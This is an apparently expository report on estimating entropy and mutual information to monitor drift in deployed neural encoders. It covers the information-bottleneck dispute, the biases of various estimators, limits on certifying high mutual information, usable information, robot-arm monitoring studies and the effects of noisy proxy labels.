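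Researchers have often avoided both problems by sorting the vectors into bins, but the estimate then depends on the size of the bins. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) gives an example with 512 points in four equally large clusters. If one bin holds nearly all the points, the estimated information about the input is close to zero. The estimate is 2 bits if each cluster has its own bin, and 9 bits (log₂ 512) if each point does. Geiger also notes that widening the bins has the same effect as shrinking the vectors, so an operator who sees binned entropy fall can't tell from that number alone whether the vectors have lost detail or only become smaller.

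### The information-bottleneck dispute

A long dispute about how neural networks learn arose from confusing a network's information with the bins used to measure it. Under the information bottleneck, a principle from 1999, a representation should keep I(X; Z) as small as possible while keeping I(S; Z) above a set level. That is, it should discard whatever doesn't help to predict the state.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that ordinary training makes a network discard information about its input while keeping information about the class, even when the training objective doesn't require it. They trained small networks, whose layers shrank from 12 neurons to 2, to sort 4,096 input patterns into two classes. They divided each neuron's output, which tanh keeps between −1 and 1, into 30 equal bins and calculated how much information each layer carried about the input and the class throughout training.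 Information about the class rose during a short first phase, and information about the input fell during a much longer second phase. They called this fall compression and believed it was largely why deep networks avoid overfitting, which means learning peculiarities of the training examples that don't carry over to new ones.

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) reproduced the result, then replaced the tanh activation function with ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. The compression phase disappeared. They explained why using a single neuron. As its weight grows during training, tanh pushes nearly every output towards −1 or 1, into the two outermost bins, and the binned information drops to about 1 bit. ReLU has no upper limit, so its positive outputs keep spreading over more bins.

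Saxe and colleagues also found no clear causal link between compression and performance on new data. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy recount that a tanh network trained on only 30% of the examples overfitted badly but still compressed. Consistent with part of the original intuition, networks did lose information about inputs that were irrelevant to the task, but they lost it while learning the task, not in a later phase.

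In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues investigated what the binned figures had been measuring. The true information in the original networks was constant or infinite, so the rises and falls must have come from the estimates. With sufficiently narrow bins, the estimate for every hidden layer stayed near log₂ 4,096, or 12 bits, for almost all of training.

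They then built networks with random noise added to each hidden neuron, which makes the information finite and dependent on the weights. In a noisy version of the tanh network, information about the input did fall during training, as the vectors of inputs from the same class gathered into tight clusters where the noise made them hard to tell apart. Constraining the weights prevented the clustering and almost entirely removed the compression, while test accuracy rose from 97% to 98%. Binned entropy tracked the clustering in networks with and without noise. The "compression" of 2017 was therefore a real change in geometry rather than a loss of information.

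Later work has mostly weakened the case for a link between compression and performance. Geiger reviewed about twenty studies and found the evidence against a causal link more convincing than the evidence for one. In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) trained 375 networks in which the measured neurons could output only 0 or 1, so the information was finite without added bins or noise. Compression late in training was common, but the rank correlation between information about the input and accuracy ranged from −0.76 to 0.86, depending on the network and dataset. They suggest this is because a representation can become compressed by losing either irrelevant detail or useful information.

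Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, compared about 500 trained models, all with some form of noise. Overall, models with tighter clusters carried more information about their inputs, though the relationship reversed in some training setups. Earlier work by Goldfeld and colleagues had suggested that tighter clusters go with less information. Both findings can hold, because Goldfeld and colleagues followed single networks through training, while Adilova and colleagues compared finished ones. Strong noise can also lower information without tightening any clusters. A measure of cluster tightness therefore can't replace a measure of information when tracking drift.

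Some researchers still defend the original theory. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) reformulates it around synergy, the extra predictive power inputs have when combined, and claims clear compression phases where the standard version fails. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) still describes the findings on ReLU as conflicting.

### Why a discrete state avoids the infinity

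The dispute mostly concerned I(X; Z). When S is one of a finite number of classes, I(S; Z) is finite, because it equals H(S) − H(S | Z) and both terms lie between 0 and H(S). The vector can't remove more uncertainty about the diagnosis than there was to begin with, however precise it is. State ambiguity, H(S | Z), is also well defined, because it is an average of ordinary entropies, each over a few states, and doesn't involve the logarithm of a density of Z.

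The mutual information can still be infinite when S is continuous, such as a mouse's exact position in a maze, because the vector might determine S perfectly. The operator must therefore choose a resolution for S, for instance by dividing the maze into 10 cm sections, and use it for every measurement.

Even with a sound definition, the quantity is hard to measure. If every vector in a dataset is unique, each one occurs with exactly one label. Simple counting then gives a state ambiguity of zero, even if the labels are random. Geiger describes the same effect with very small bins, where the estimate of I(S; Z) rises to H(S).

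A less obvious difficulty is that a network may lose no information about the image. If different images always produce different vectors, the image can in principle be recovered from the vector, so H(S | Z) equals H(S | X). In one of Goldfeld and colleagues' networks for handwritten digits, dividing each neuron's output into two bins was enough to give nearly all of 10,000 images different codes. The state ambiguity of such an encoder measures how informative the images are to a decoder of unlimited power, but a clinic needs to know how much a limited decoder, such as the model's own output layer, can extract.

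### Four repairs and what they cost

An operator who wants to track dispersion, or any other entropy of the vectors themselves, has to make it finite and comparable from month to month. Every available method requires choosing a parameter, such as a noise level or a bin width, and the trend is meaningless if that choice changes between measurements.

Goldfeld and colleagues added independent normal noise with a fixed standard deviation β to each neuron. Once the input is known, only the noise is uncertain, and its differential entropy is (d/2) log₂(2πeβ²) for d neurons. Subtracting this from the total differential entropy of the noisy vector gives a finite answer. In a test on handwritten digits, the network made 50 errors on average without noise, 51 with β at 0.1 and about 2,200 with β at 0.5.

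The amount of data required is a more serious obstacle. Any good estimator of this kind needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. For the small tanh network, keeping the error to about 1.2 bits required 4 billion samples in theory, although 4 million were enough in practice.

Noise of fixed size also doesn't solve the problem of scale. Suppose the 4,096 numbers are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, and β is 0.1. The information about the input is then

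I(X; Z + noise) = (4,096 / 2) × log₂(1 + 1/β²)

or about 13,600 bits. If the vectors grow by 1%, it rises by 58 bits, almost as much as differential entropy did. Halving β instead would add about 4,100 bits.

Multiplying each number by random noise avoids this, because the noise grows with the vector, so a uniform change of scale has no effect. Adilova and colleagues prove that such noise, a form of the training technique called dropout, gives finite information for a wide class of networks. But developers normally switch dropout off at release, so a monitor would have to switch it back on and would then measure a slightly different model from the one in use.

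An operator can also fix the quantisation by keeping the same bins for the life of the model, but the borders need care when outputs have no upper limit. For their ReLU networks, Saxe and colleagues placed 100 bins between the smallest and largest values seen in training, but after release nobody knows the largest value in advance. If one extreme image doubles the range and the software stretches its 100 bins to fit, binned entropy can fall by about 1 bit per neuron even though the other vectors haven't changed. It is safer to keep the original borders and put extreme values in the end bins.

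Some deployed models already round their internal numbers to 8 bits to save computing power, so the quantisation is part of the system. But the number of possible codes is enormous. Nothnagel and Geiger calculate that a reliable estimate for a layer of even eight such neurons would require about 10³⁵ samples. If neurons output only 0 or 1, 10,000 samples are enough for about ten neurons. With more neurons, the estimate levels off at log₂ of the number of samples, and a monitor would again be counting images.

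**Normalisation frozen at release** divides each number in the vector by its standard deviation in the reference window. This removes arbitrary units and makes layers easier to compare, but it doesn't make I(X; Z) finite, and a later 1% increase in scale still adds 59 bits. Recalculating the standard deviations every month would hide that increase, but it would also create false changes when the mix of patients shifts. Suppose a vector has one number, which averages −1 for healthy patients and 1 for sick ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group. If the groups go from equally common to 90% healthy, the overall standard deviation falls from 1.12 to 0.78. After monthly normalisation, within-state dispersion appears to rise by 0.52 bits, even though patients in each group produce the same codes as before.

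**Low-dimensional projections.** A projection reduces a long vector to a few weighted sums of its numbers. *Sliced Mutual Information* (2021) averages the mutual information over random one-dimensional projections. This average is much easier to estimate than the mutual information between the full vectors, and never exceeds it. *k-Sliced Mutual Information* (2022) extends the method to projections with several dimensions. *InfoAtlas* (2026), which uses 32 five-dimensional projections, warns that slicing can miss some kinds of dependence and that a limited number of projections can miss rare but informative directions.

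A random projection can lose almost all of the information a vector carries about a diagnosis. Suppose the vectors for two equally common diagnoses differ in only one of 4,096 directions, by four standard deviations, with equal noise in every direction. The full vector carries about 0.9 bits about the diagnosis. On a typical random projection, the difference shrinks by a factor of 64, and the average information is less than a thousandth of a bit. Choosing the projection from labelled data at release would keep the useful direction, but it could miss information that later moved to other directions. A random projection also has to be drawn once and saved, because drawing a new one each month would change the result even if the vectors stayed the same.

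## How can conditional entropy be estimated when the true state is known?

Suppose a hospital has last month's X-rays, the encoder's vector for each one and a confirmed diagnosis for every patient. It wants to know the within-state dispersion, H(Z | S), and the state ambiguity, H(S | Z). Both depend on unknown probabilities, so the hospital has to estimate these entropies from its sample. Several estimators are available, but the error of most of them depends on the sample size, so a drop in the number of patients can look like a change in the encoder.

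### Counting

If there are few codes, an operator can estimate conditional entropy by counting. The operator can group the vectors from release into, say, 50 clusters, save the cluster centres and replace every later vector with the number of its nearest centre. Counting how often each cluster occurs with each diagnosis then gives the frequencies to put into the entropy formulas. The result is called the plug-in estimate.

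Plug-in entropies are too low on average. Twelve rolls of a fair die rarely show each face exactly twice, and any other result has an entropy below log₂ 6. The usual remedy, the Miller–Madow correction, adds (K − 1)/(2N) nats for K possible outcomes and N samples. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) applies it to tables of two variables. With K codes and M states, the joint entropy is too low by about (KM − 1)/(2N) nats. Subtracting the error in H(Z) and converting to bits gives

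error in H(S | Z) ≈ −K(M − 1) / (2N ln 2)

error in I(S; Z) ≈ +(K − 1)(M − 1) / (2N ln 2)

With 50 clusters and five diagnoses, the estimated state ambiguity is too low by 0.14 bits for 1,000 patients and by 0.014 bits for 10,000. If the hospital compares 10,000 X-rays from release with 1,000 from last month, the ambiguity seems to fall by about 0.13 bits even when nothing has changed, and a real rise of that size would not show up.

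The correction helps only when the samples far outnumber the cells of the table. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) tested it on tables from neural networks. When there were fewer than about 5 distinct codes per 100 samples, the correction averaged 0.11 bits, less than the variation between training runs. Above about 30 per 100, it averaged 3.7 bits and made some estimates of mutual information negative, although true mutual information is never below zero. When three more elaborate corrections failed, their estimates showed no such obvious sign of error.

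The operator also has to choose a value for K. *Entropy estimators for Markovian sequences* (2023) counts only the outcomes that occur in the sample, which is convenient but omits possible outcomes that haven't occurred yet. Paninski (2003) warns that bias can remain after correction and that standard confidence intervals can be far too narrow. A simple precaution is to draw samples of the same size from the reference window and the current month. Most of the bias then cancels, unless the number of occupied cells has changed.

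Clustering discards detail, so the ambiguity given the cluster is at least as high as the ambiguity given the full vector, apart from sampling error. The dispersion of the cluster numbers can't exceed log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, and it doesn't measure movement within a cluster.

### Fitting a Gaussian to each state

An operator who wants the dispersion of the vectors themselves can assume that each diagnosis produces a Gaussian cloud. For each state s, the program calculates the covariance matrix Σ_s, which records how much each of the d numbers varies and how they vary together. The differential entropy of the cloud is

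h(Z | S = s) = ½ log₂ [ (2πe)^d det Σ_s ]

The determinant det Σ_s is the square of a volume, so a cloud that fills more space has higher entropy. The dispersion is the average of these entropies over the states, weighted by how often each state occurs.

The method fails when a state has too few samples. The vectors of 30 patients span at most 29 dimensions around their mean. If each vector has 50 numbers, the determinant of the covariance matrix is therefore zero and the entropy is minus infinity. With 4,096 numbers per vector, every diagnosis would need at least 4,097 patients for the entropy to be finite.

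Even a finite estimate can be far too low when there are few patients. For truly Gaussian vectors of 50 numbers, statistical theory predicts that the estimate will be too low by about 11 bits on average with 100 patients and 0.9 bits with 1,000. The vectors for a rare disease could therefore appear to become more dispersed only because the hospital saw more cases. The operator can reduce the error by ignoring the correlations between numbers or by pulling the covariance matrix towards a simpler one, but has to keep the same settings from month to month.

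The clouds may not be Gaussian either. The Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given covariance, so with plenty of data the fit can only overstate the dispersion. Suppose two makes of scanner give healthy patients codes around −10 and 10, with a standard deviation of 1 around each. The true entropy is 3.0 bits, but the Gaussian formula gives 5.4. If the gap between the scanners doubles, the Gaussian estimate rises by one bit, although the true entropy stays the same.

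### Distances between neighbours

Nearest-neighbour methods make no assumption about the overall shape. If a patient's third-nearest neighbour is close, the density around that patient is high. The Kozachenko–Leonenko estimator finds the distance ε_i from each vector to its k-th nearest neighbour and calculates, in nats,

h(Z) ≈ ψ(N) − ψ(k) + ln V_d + (d/N) Σ ln ε_i

Here V_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. Applying the formula within each state and averaging the results gives the dispersion. Exact duplicates are a problem in practice, because if k + 1 patients in one state have the same vector, a distance is zero and the estimate is minus infinity.

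Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger adapted the idea to mutual information in 2004, in an estimator now known as KSG. A variant for a discrete state, such as a diagnosis, finds each patient's k-th nearest neighbour with the same diagnosis, then counts how many patients of any diagnosis are at least that close. Calling this count m and the number of patients with the diagnosis N_s,

I(S; Z) ≈ ψ(N) + ψ(k) − average ψ(N_s) − average ψ(m)

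Suppose there are two diagnoses with 500 patients each, and k is 3. If the diagnoses form separate clusters, each patient's three nearest neighbors all have the same diagnosis as that patient, so m is 3 and the estimate is 1 bit. If the diagnoses are completely mixed, m averages about 6 and the estimate is close to zero. Subtracting the estimate from H(S) gives the state ambiguity.

*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) tested such methods on vectors made from real images. The researchers paired photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, so that the two shared only their class, which fixed the true mutual information in advance. They used a trained network to turn the photographs into vectors. For vectors of 16 numbers, KSG was within 0.01 nats of the true value at every level from 0 to 2.3 nats.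 A weighted version of Kozachenko–Leonenko had an error equal to the true value at every level, which suggests that it detected no information. For vectors of 512 numbers, neither method finished within the time limit.

Each pair in this benchmark consisted of two vectors, not a vector and a label, so the errors may not carry over exactly. The results still suggest that an operator should compress the vectors before measuring distances, and should first test the estimator on data with a known answer.

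### Neural estimators

A neural estimator trains a second network, the critic, to tell real pairs from shuffled ones. A real pair is a patient's vector with that patient's diagnosis, and a shuffled pair has somebody else's diagnosis. If the critic can't tell them apart, it has found no information. MINE, short for Mutual Information Neural Estimation, adjusts the critic's score T(s, z) to make this expression as large as possible:

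I(S; Z) ≥ average of T over real pairs − ln [ average of e^T over shuffled pairs ]

InfoNCE instead trains the critic to identify a vector's true partner among K candidates. It also gives a lower bound on the mutual information, but the bound cannot exceed ln K, even when the true value does.

On the 512-number vectors, Foresti and colleagues found that MINE came within 0.05 nats of the true value and InfoNCE within 0.03. On raw images of handwritten digits, MINE's error rose to 0.40 nats when the true value was 2.3, and they report that such methods failed completely on raw CIFAR-10 images. The better accuracy on vectors helps monitoring, because a deployed encoder has already compressed its inputs.

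Mutual information is harder to estimate when its true value is high. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, tested several estimators on Gaussian pairs, with 128 new samples at each training step. When the true value was 106 nats, MINE gave 35 and InfoNCE gave 4.85, which is ln 128. In *InfoBridge* (2025), both again failed to estimate high values accurately in a test with 100,000 training samples. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) reports a case with only ten numbers per variable in which every estimator was too low, even with effectively unlimited data.

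A monitor that distinguishes five diagnoses needs to measure at most 1.6 nats (2.3 bits), so the high values don't matter. Training does matter, because the hospital would have to train a critic every month and the estimate depends on how well the training went. If the critic is flexible and the hospital scores it on the patients it was trained on, memorised cases will inflate the estimate. Using separate patients for training and scoring avoids this.

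Foresti and colleagues conclude that no estimator is best in every case. Nearest-neighbour methods did best on short vectors. Newer diffusion-based methods worked better for high values but needed more samples, and one of them, MINDE-J, was off by about 4 nats when the true value was zero.

### The logarithmic limit

McAllester and Stratos proved that a better algorithm cannot remove the difficulty with high values. Suppose a method takes N samples and returns a number B, and that for every possible distribution the true mutual information is at least B with 99% probability. Then for any distribution and any N of 50 or more, with probability at least 96%,

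B ≤ 2 ln N + 5 nats

With 1,000 samples, the method can guarantee at most about 27 bits. A million samples raise the limit to 47 bits, and guaranteeing 100 bits would take about 90 trillion samples.

The proof depends on events too rare to appear in the sample. If all 1,000 vectors in a sample are different, they might come from an unlimited variety or from a fixed set of several million. A fixed set limits the entropy and therefore the mutual information. Since the sample looks the same either way, a method that must be right in both cases cannot return a number above that limit. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the MINE paper's proof that a modest number of samples would be enough.

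The theorem shows that a large I(X; Z | S), the dispersion of a frozen encoder, cannot be certified without assumptions about the distribution. The dispersion of a 4,096-number vector with a little added noise can be thousands of bits, far more than can be certified from any realistic sample without such assumptions.

This limit does not rule out measuring how much a vector reveals about a handful of diagnoses, because that information is at most a few bits. It also does not rule out estimates without a guarantee or methods that make assumptions. McAllester and Stratos's method fits one probability model to a variable alone and another to the same variable given its partner, then subtracts the second model's loss from the first's. In their test on Gaussian data, the method estimated 104 nats when the true value was 106, using models whose shape was correct or nearly correct.

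### The log loss of a refitted decoder

A simpler way to estimate state ambiguity is to train a decoder to predict S from Z and measure its log loss. As with the frozen decoder, mismatch can only increase the loss, which is therefore an upper bound on H(S | Z), and a better decoder tightens the bound.

To estimate today's ambiguity, the hospital has to fit the decoder to today's data. It can split last month's patients into five groups, train on four, score the fifth, and repeat until every patient has a score from a decoder trained without that patient's data. H(S) minus the average loss is then a lower bound on the mutual information, apart from sampling error.

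Comparing the refitted decoder with the frozen one helps find the cause of a problem. Suppose the frozen decoder has a loss of 1.2 bits on current data and the refitted one has a loss of 0.7 bits. The ambiguity is at most 0.7 bits, and at least 0.5 bits of the frozen decoder's loss comes from mismatch. For the blood-cell encoders, refitting the decoder on each new dataset would show how much information about cell type the codes had kept.

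Because the loss is an average, it is also fairly easy to put an error margin on it. McAllester and Stratos give a standard formula. If no single loss can exceed F, the true average lies, with probability 1 − δ, within

± F √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

of the measured one. Suppose the decoder never gives any diagnosis a probability below 1%, so that F is log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. At 95% confidence, the margin is 0.29 bits for 1,000 patients and 0.09 bits for 10,000. These are worst-case figures, and the real error is usually smaller. They apply to scoring one fixed decoder and not to the luck involved in training it.

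Small samples also make the decoder worse. For a simple decoder such as logistic regression, a textbook approximation puts the extra loss at p/(2n) nats for p adjustable weights and n training cases, provided that the model fits and n is much larger than p. With two diagnoses and a 512-number vector, p is 513. Training on 50,000 patients adds about 0.007 bits, and training on 5,000 adds 0.074. A hospital that trained its decoder on 50,000 patients at release and 5,000 last month would see an apparent rise in ambiguity of 0.07 bits from the difference in sample size alone. Using equal samples fixes this problem too.

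### Usable information

A decoder's loss depends on its type. Suppose an encoder produces two numbers, a and b, each either −1 or 1. At release, a is 1 for sick patients and −1 for healthy ones, and b is always 1. Later, a fault inverts half of the images. In those images a has the opposite sign and b is −1. The product a × b still gives the right diagnosis, so the state ambiguity is still zero. But a linear decoder, which can only add up weighted numbers, now does no better than guessing, and its lowest possible loss has risen from 0 to 1 bit.

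*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), by Xu and colleagues, gives this difference a formal definition. It uses the example of an encrypted message, which in Shannon's sense contains a great deal of information about an opponent's plans but is useless to anyone who can't decrypt it. Let V be a family of decoders, such as all linear ones. The uncertainty that remains for this family is the loss of its best member q:

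H_V(S | Z) = minimum over q in V of the average of −log₂ q(s | z)

Usable information is the reduction in uncertainty compared with the best member that ignores Z:

I_V(Z → S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S | Z)

If V contains every possible decoder, usable information is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, the order of the variables matters, because predicting a diagnosis from a vector is a different task from predicting a vector from a diagnosis. Processing can also increase usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that processing only makes existing information easier to extract, as when a model learns more easily from embeddings than from short strings of words. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes how a highly nonlinear code can contain much information that a simple decoder can't use.

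Usable information is never negative, because the family includes decoders that ignore the vector. A particular decoder can still do worse than one that ignores it. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of the measure for single cases, which is negative when the model would have predicted better without the input. In the parcel depot, after the stickers were swapped, the frozen decoder did worse on average than a decoder that had no information about the parcel, with a loss of 2.69 bits compared with 2 bits.

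Usable information depends on the family, so the operator should choose one at release and keep it. A sensible choice is the family of the model's output layer, which is often linear. An increase in H_V(S | Z) then shows that retraining the output layer alone would not restore the old performance. Fitting a more powerful decoder as well would show whether the information is still there in another form. In the example above, such a decoder would recover all of the information.

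### Measures of spread that avoid densities

Because dispersion is so hard to estimate, an operator may prefer a simpler measure of spread, calculated separately for each state.

The within-class covariance is the matrix Σ_s from the Gaussian fit. Its trace is the sum of the variances of all d numbers, which equals the average squared distance from the state's mean. The trace is zero only if every vector in the state is the same, and a few patients are enough to estimate it.

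The effective rank measures how many directions the cloud spreads in. One version divides the eigenvalues of Σ_s, which are the variances along the cloud's main axes, by their sum. It then takes the entropy of the resulting fractions in nats and raises e to that power. A cloud that spreads equally in ten directions has an effective rank of 10, and one that lies along a line has an effective rank of 1.

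The table compares both with the true dispersion for a round Gaussian cloud of two-number vectors.

| | At release | Every distance doubles | Variances change from 1 and 1 to 1.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion (bits) | 4.09 | 6.09 | 2.90 |
| Total variance | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Effective rank | 2 | 2 | 1.22 |

Total variance measures only the size of the distribution, and effective rank only its shape. The determinant in the Gaussian formula depends on both, which is also why estimating it takes so many samples.

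Matrix-based entropy works with pairs of patients. The program calculates a similarity for each pair, which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 with distance, and puts the results in an n × n matrix. After division by n, the eigenvalues sum to 1, and their entropy is

−Σ λ_i log₂ λ_i

If all the vectors are the same, the result is 0. Four tight, equally large groups that are far apart give 2 bits. If every vector is far from every other, the result is log₂ n, which again depends only on the number of images. The operator has to choose and save a setting for how quickly similarity falls with distance, as with bin width, because it affects the result.

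Diffusion spectral entropy converts similar pairwise values into the probabilities of a random walk that jumps between nearby vectors. For a walk of t steps, it raises the absolute value of each eigenvalue to the power t, rescales the results to sum to 1, and takes their entropy. More steps suppress the small eigenvalues, which mostly reflect noise. Four separate groups again give 2 bits. With enough steps, a single connected cloud gives almost 0 bits however wide it is, so the measure then depends more on the number of groups than on their spread.

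Like H(Z | S), all four measures can rise when one state starts to produce more varied codes. But none of them is the entropy of the vectors, so none can replace H(Z | S) in the formulas that link dispersion to mutual information. They also share the main weakness of H(Z | S) and would not detect the depot's shared sticker.

### A robot arm with noisy sensors

In *Mutual Information Tracks Policy Coherence in Reinforcement Learning*, Reid, Hafez and Nazeri (2025) estimated information by counting in a simulated deployment. They trained a robot arm to reach for targets, froze its policy (the network that chooses its actions) and ran it for 20,000 more steps. From step 10,000, they added random noise to either the arm's sensor readings or its movements. They calculated each measure over sliding windows of 2,000 steps.

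In this study, S is the arm's distance from the target in three dimensions, with 10 bins per dimension, giving 1,000 possible states. A is the action, with 7 levels per dimension, giving 343 possible actions, and S′ is the next state. The study recorded no internal vectors, so I(S; A) measures how closely the arm's actions follow its state, not what its network represents. The table gives the change, in bits, after the noise began. The noise variance was 0.1 in both cases.

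| | Noise in movements | Noise in sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Information between state and action, I(S; A) | +0.003 | −0.058 |
| Information between action and next state, I(A; S′) | −0.177 | −0.668 |
| Information between state–action pair and next state, I(S, A; S′) | −0.119 | −0.589 |
| Information between state and next state, I(S; S′) | −0.80 | −1.83 |
| Entropy of states, H(S) | −0.034 | −0.093 |
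| Entropy of actions, H(A) | −0.049 | −0.218 |

Reid and colleagues conclude that the pattern can distinguish a faulty sensor from a faulty motor. Their abstract describes "pronounced drops in state-action coupling" under sensor noise, but I(S; A) fell by only 0.058 bits, compared with the 2.83 bits it had reached by the end of training. The measures that involve the next state changed far more. They changed in the same direction for both faults, so much of the distinction depends on the size of the drop, which also varies with the strength of the fault. With ten times the variance, noise in the movements reduced I(S; S′) by 1.32 bits. The detailed results come from a single run, although the paper reports the same general pattern in four runs.

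Low counts also make the change in I(S; A) during training harder to interpret. It rose from 0.84 to 2.83 bits, which the paper interprets as a policy becoming more coherent, but the 0.84 figure comes from only 5,000 steps spread over a table with 343,000 cells.

The following estimate of the bias is this report's own. Suppose that the untrained arm's actions had nothing to do with its state, so that the true I(S; A) was zero. Putting all 1,000 states and 343 actions into the bias formula gives 49 bits, which is impossible, since the information can't exceed log₂ 343, or 8.4 bits. Most of those cells were probably empty. The reported entropies give a better idea of how many states and actions were really in use. H(S) was 3.385 bits, equivalent to 2^3.385 or about 10.4 equally common states. H(A) was 8.366 bits, equivalent to about 330 equally common actions. The bias is then

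(10.4 − 1) × (330 − 1) / (2 × 5,000 × ln 2) ≈ 0.45 bits

With only about 1.5 steps per cell, this formula underestimates the bias. Calculating the expected plug-in estimate directly gives a bias of about 0.5 bits if the states are equally common, or about 0.7 bits if each state is 23% rarer than the one before, which fits the same H(S). So 0.5 to 0.7 of the initial 0.84 bits could be bias. The final 2.83 bits come from 200,000 steps, for which the formula gives a bias of only about 0.01 bits. The rise during training is therefore real, and probably larger than the paper reports.

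The results after the noise began are more doubtful, because each window has only 2,000 steps. The arm visited about 27 states and used about 150 different actions before the noise, and about 38 states and 61 actions after. If every combination could occur, the bias in I(S; A) would fall from 1.4 to 0.8 bits. A trained arm uses far fewer combinations, so the true bias is smaller, but a change of 0.058 bits could easily come from bias alone. The fall of 1.83 bits in I(S; S′) is more reliable, because the same formula gives a bias of about 0.24 bits before the noise and 0.49 bits after, which would have made the fall look smaller.

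In a follow-up, Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, monitored 21 simulated running robots with related measures. Their main one is

P = I(S, A; S′) / [ H(S) + H(A) + H(S′) ]

An alarm on any of four measures detected 89% of the introduced faults, compared with 44% for an alarm on the robot's reward. However, the paper reports no separate test for false alarms. An alarm went off if any window after the fault was more than three standard deviations from the baseline. With about 120 separate windows, even a single measure with normally distributed fluctuations would set off at least one alarm in roughly 28% of trials without a fault.

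Hafez and colleagues also found that P was about 0.33 for trained robots, and interpret this as a basic cost of acting on observations. However, their windows had only 300 steps, and each symbol combined several variables. If every state, action and next state in a window were different, the plug-in estimates of each entropy and of the mutual information would all be log₂ 300, and P would be exactly 1/3 regardless of what the robot did. The paper describes no correction for this bias. Shuffling the actions and next states within each window would show how much of the 0.33 it explains.

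## What can be done when the true state cannot be observed?

An operator may not know the true state of the world, as when a screening clinic doesn't yet know which women have cancer. An operator may also lack access to the model's internal vectors, as customers of a closed language model do. The first problem remains even when an operator can read every vector, so most operators use a proxy label, Y, an imperfect stand-in for the true state such as a later outcome or an annotator's judgement.

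### What wrong labels do to the measurement

Suppose that clerks at the parcel depot record each parcel's region and get one in ten wrong at random, regardless of the code the encoder produced. The encoder is still right for 90% of parcels, but its code now agrees with the clerks' label for only 81.3%. The apparent ambiguity, H(Y | Z), is 0.99 bits, although the true ambiguity, H(S | Z), is still 0.63. The table gives the apparent ambiguity in bits for different error rates.

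| Wrong labels | Clean lens | Dusty lens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 1.36 |
| 10% | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| 20% | 1.28 | 1.65 |

If the clerks' error rate rises from 10% to 20%, the apparent ambiguity rises by 0.29 bits, and the depot might conclude that its model is drifting. Wrong labels also hide some of the real drift. Dust raises the true ambiguity by 0.73 bits, but the apparent rise is only 0.52 bits when 10% of the labels are wrong.

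Errors like the clerks' can only lower the mutual information. The information that the state and the label together share with the code can be split in two ways:

I(S; Z) + I(Y; Z | S) = I(Y; Z) + I(S; Z | Y)

If the label depends on the code only through the state, I(Y; Z | S) is zero, so

I(Y; Z) = I(S; Z) − I(S; Z | Y)

The last term can't be negative, so the proxy never overstates the information. An operator who knows the error rate of the labels can correct for it. With 10% wrong labels, an agreement of 81.3% corresponds to an encoder that is right 90% of the time. But if the clerks' error rate has risen to 20% and nobody has noticed, the same correction gives 80% for the same encoder, and the operator wrongly attributes the drop to the encoder.

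When the label and the code share errors, I(Y; Z | S) is positive and the apparent ambiguity can be too low. Suppose the clerks see the encoder's answer first, copy it half the time and otherwise record the true region. The apparent ambiguity is then 0.37 bits at release and 0.85 with dust, below the true values of 0.63 and 1.36.

### Where proxy labels come from

Annotators often work from the same input as the model, so they can share its errors without seeing its answers. After the depot starts putting west stickers on eastbound parcels, an annotator who reads the photographs will label those parcels "west". The true ambiguity rises from 0.63 to 0.95 bits, but the apparent ambiguity falls to 0.45 bits, because the labels now include only three regions and the encoder reads the stickers as accurately as before. To notice the fault, the depot needs information from outside the photograph,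 such as the address on the parcel or a complaint from a customer.

Delayed outcomes usually come from outside the input. A cancer diagnosis two years after a mammogram, for example, depends on much more than the image. But if a clinic measures outcomes too early, it counts patients with undiagnosed disease as healthy. The encoder in the early-warning example separates a tenth of patients, who have a 32% risk of disease, from the rest, who have a 2% risk. If doctors have so far confirmed only half of the cases, these risks appear to be 16% and 1%. The apparent ambiguity then falls from 0.22 to 0.14 bits, as if the encoder had improved, even though the mutual information also falls, from 0.07 to 0.03 bits, which suggests damage. The clinic can avoid this false trend by giving every group of patients the same follow-up time. It could compare six-month outcomes now with those from the reference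 window, for instance, but it would then learn about drift at least six months late.

A second sensor can provide labels at once. If its errors are independent of the encoder's, it behaves like the careless clerks. With two extra sensors, the operator can even estimate the encoder's accuracy without any true states. Suppose that the state has two values and each device has the same accuracy in both. For two devices with accuracies a and b and independent errors,

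2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

If the encoder agrees with each sensor 74% of the time and the sensors agree with each other 68% of the time, then the encoder's accuracy, a, satisfies (2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.48 / 0.36 = 0.64, so a is 90%. The calculation fails if the devices have a common fault. For example, two cameras under the same flickering lamp may make the same mistakes, which makes both look more accurate than they are.

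In a simulator, the program sets the state, so the labels are perfect. The inputs may no longer match those in deployment, because a simulator built at release reproduces P(X | S) as it was then, and that distribution may have drifted since. A simulator can show how an encoder would respond to a dusty lens but not whether the lens is dusty. Simulation is more reliable when the physics is known. In one comparison in *Learning to Test*, a program simulates a weight on a spring under the forces seen in deployment and counts how often the weight moves too far. This count controlled false alarms however few cases the program simulated, and more simulations improved its detection of danger. When a neural network predicted the movement instead, the count often missed danger near the safety limit, because the network underestimated how often the weight moved too far.

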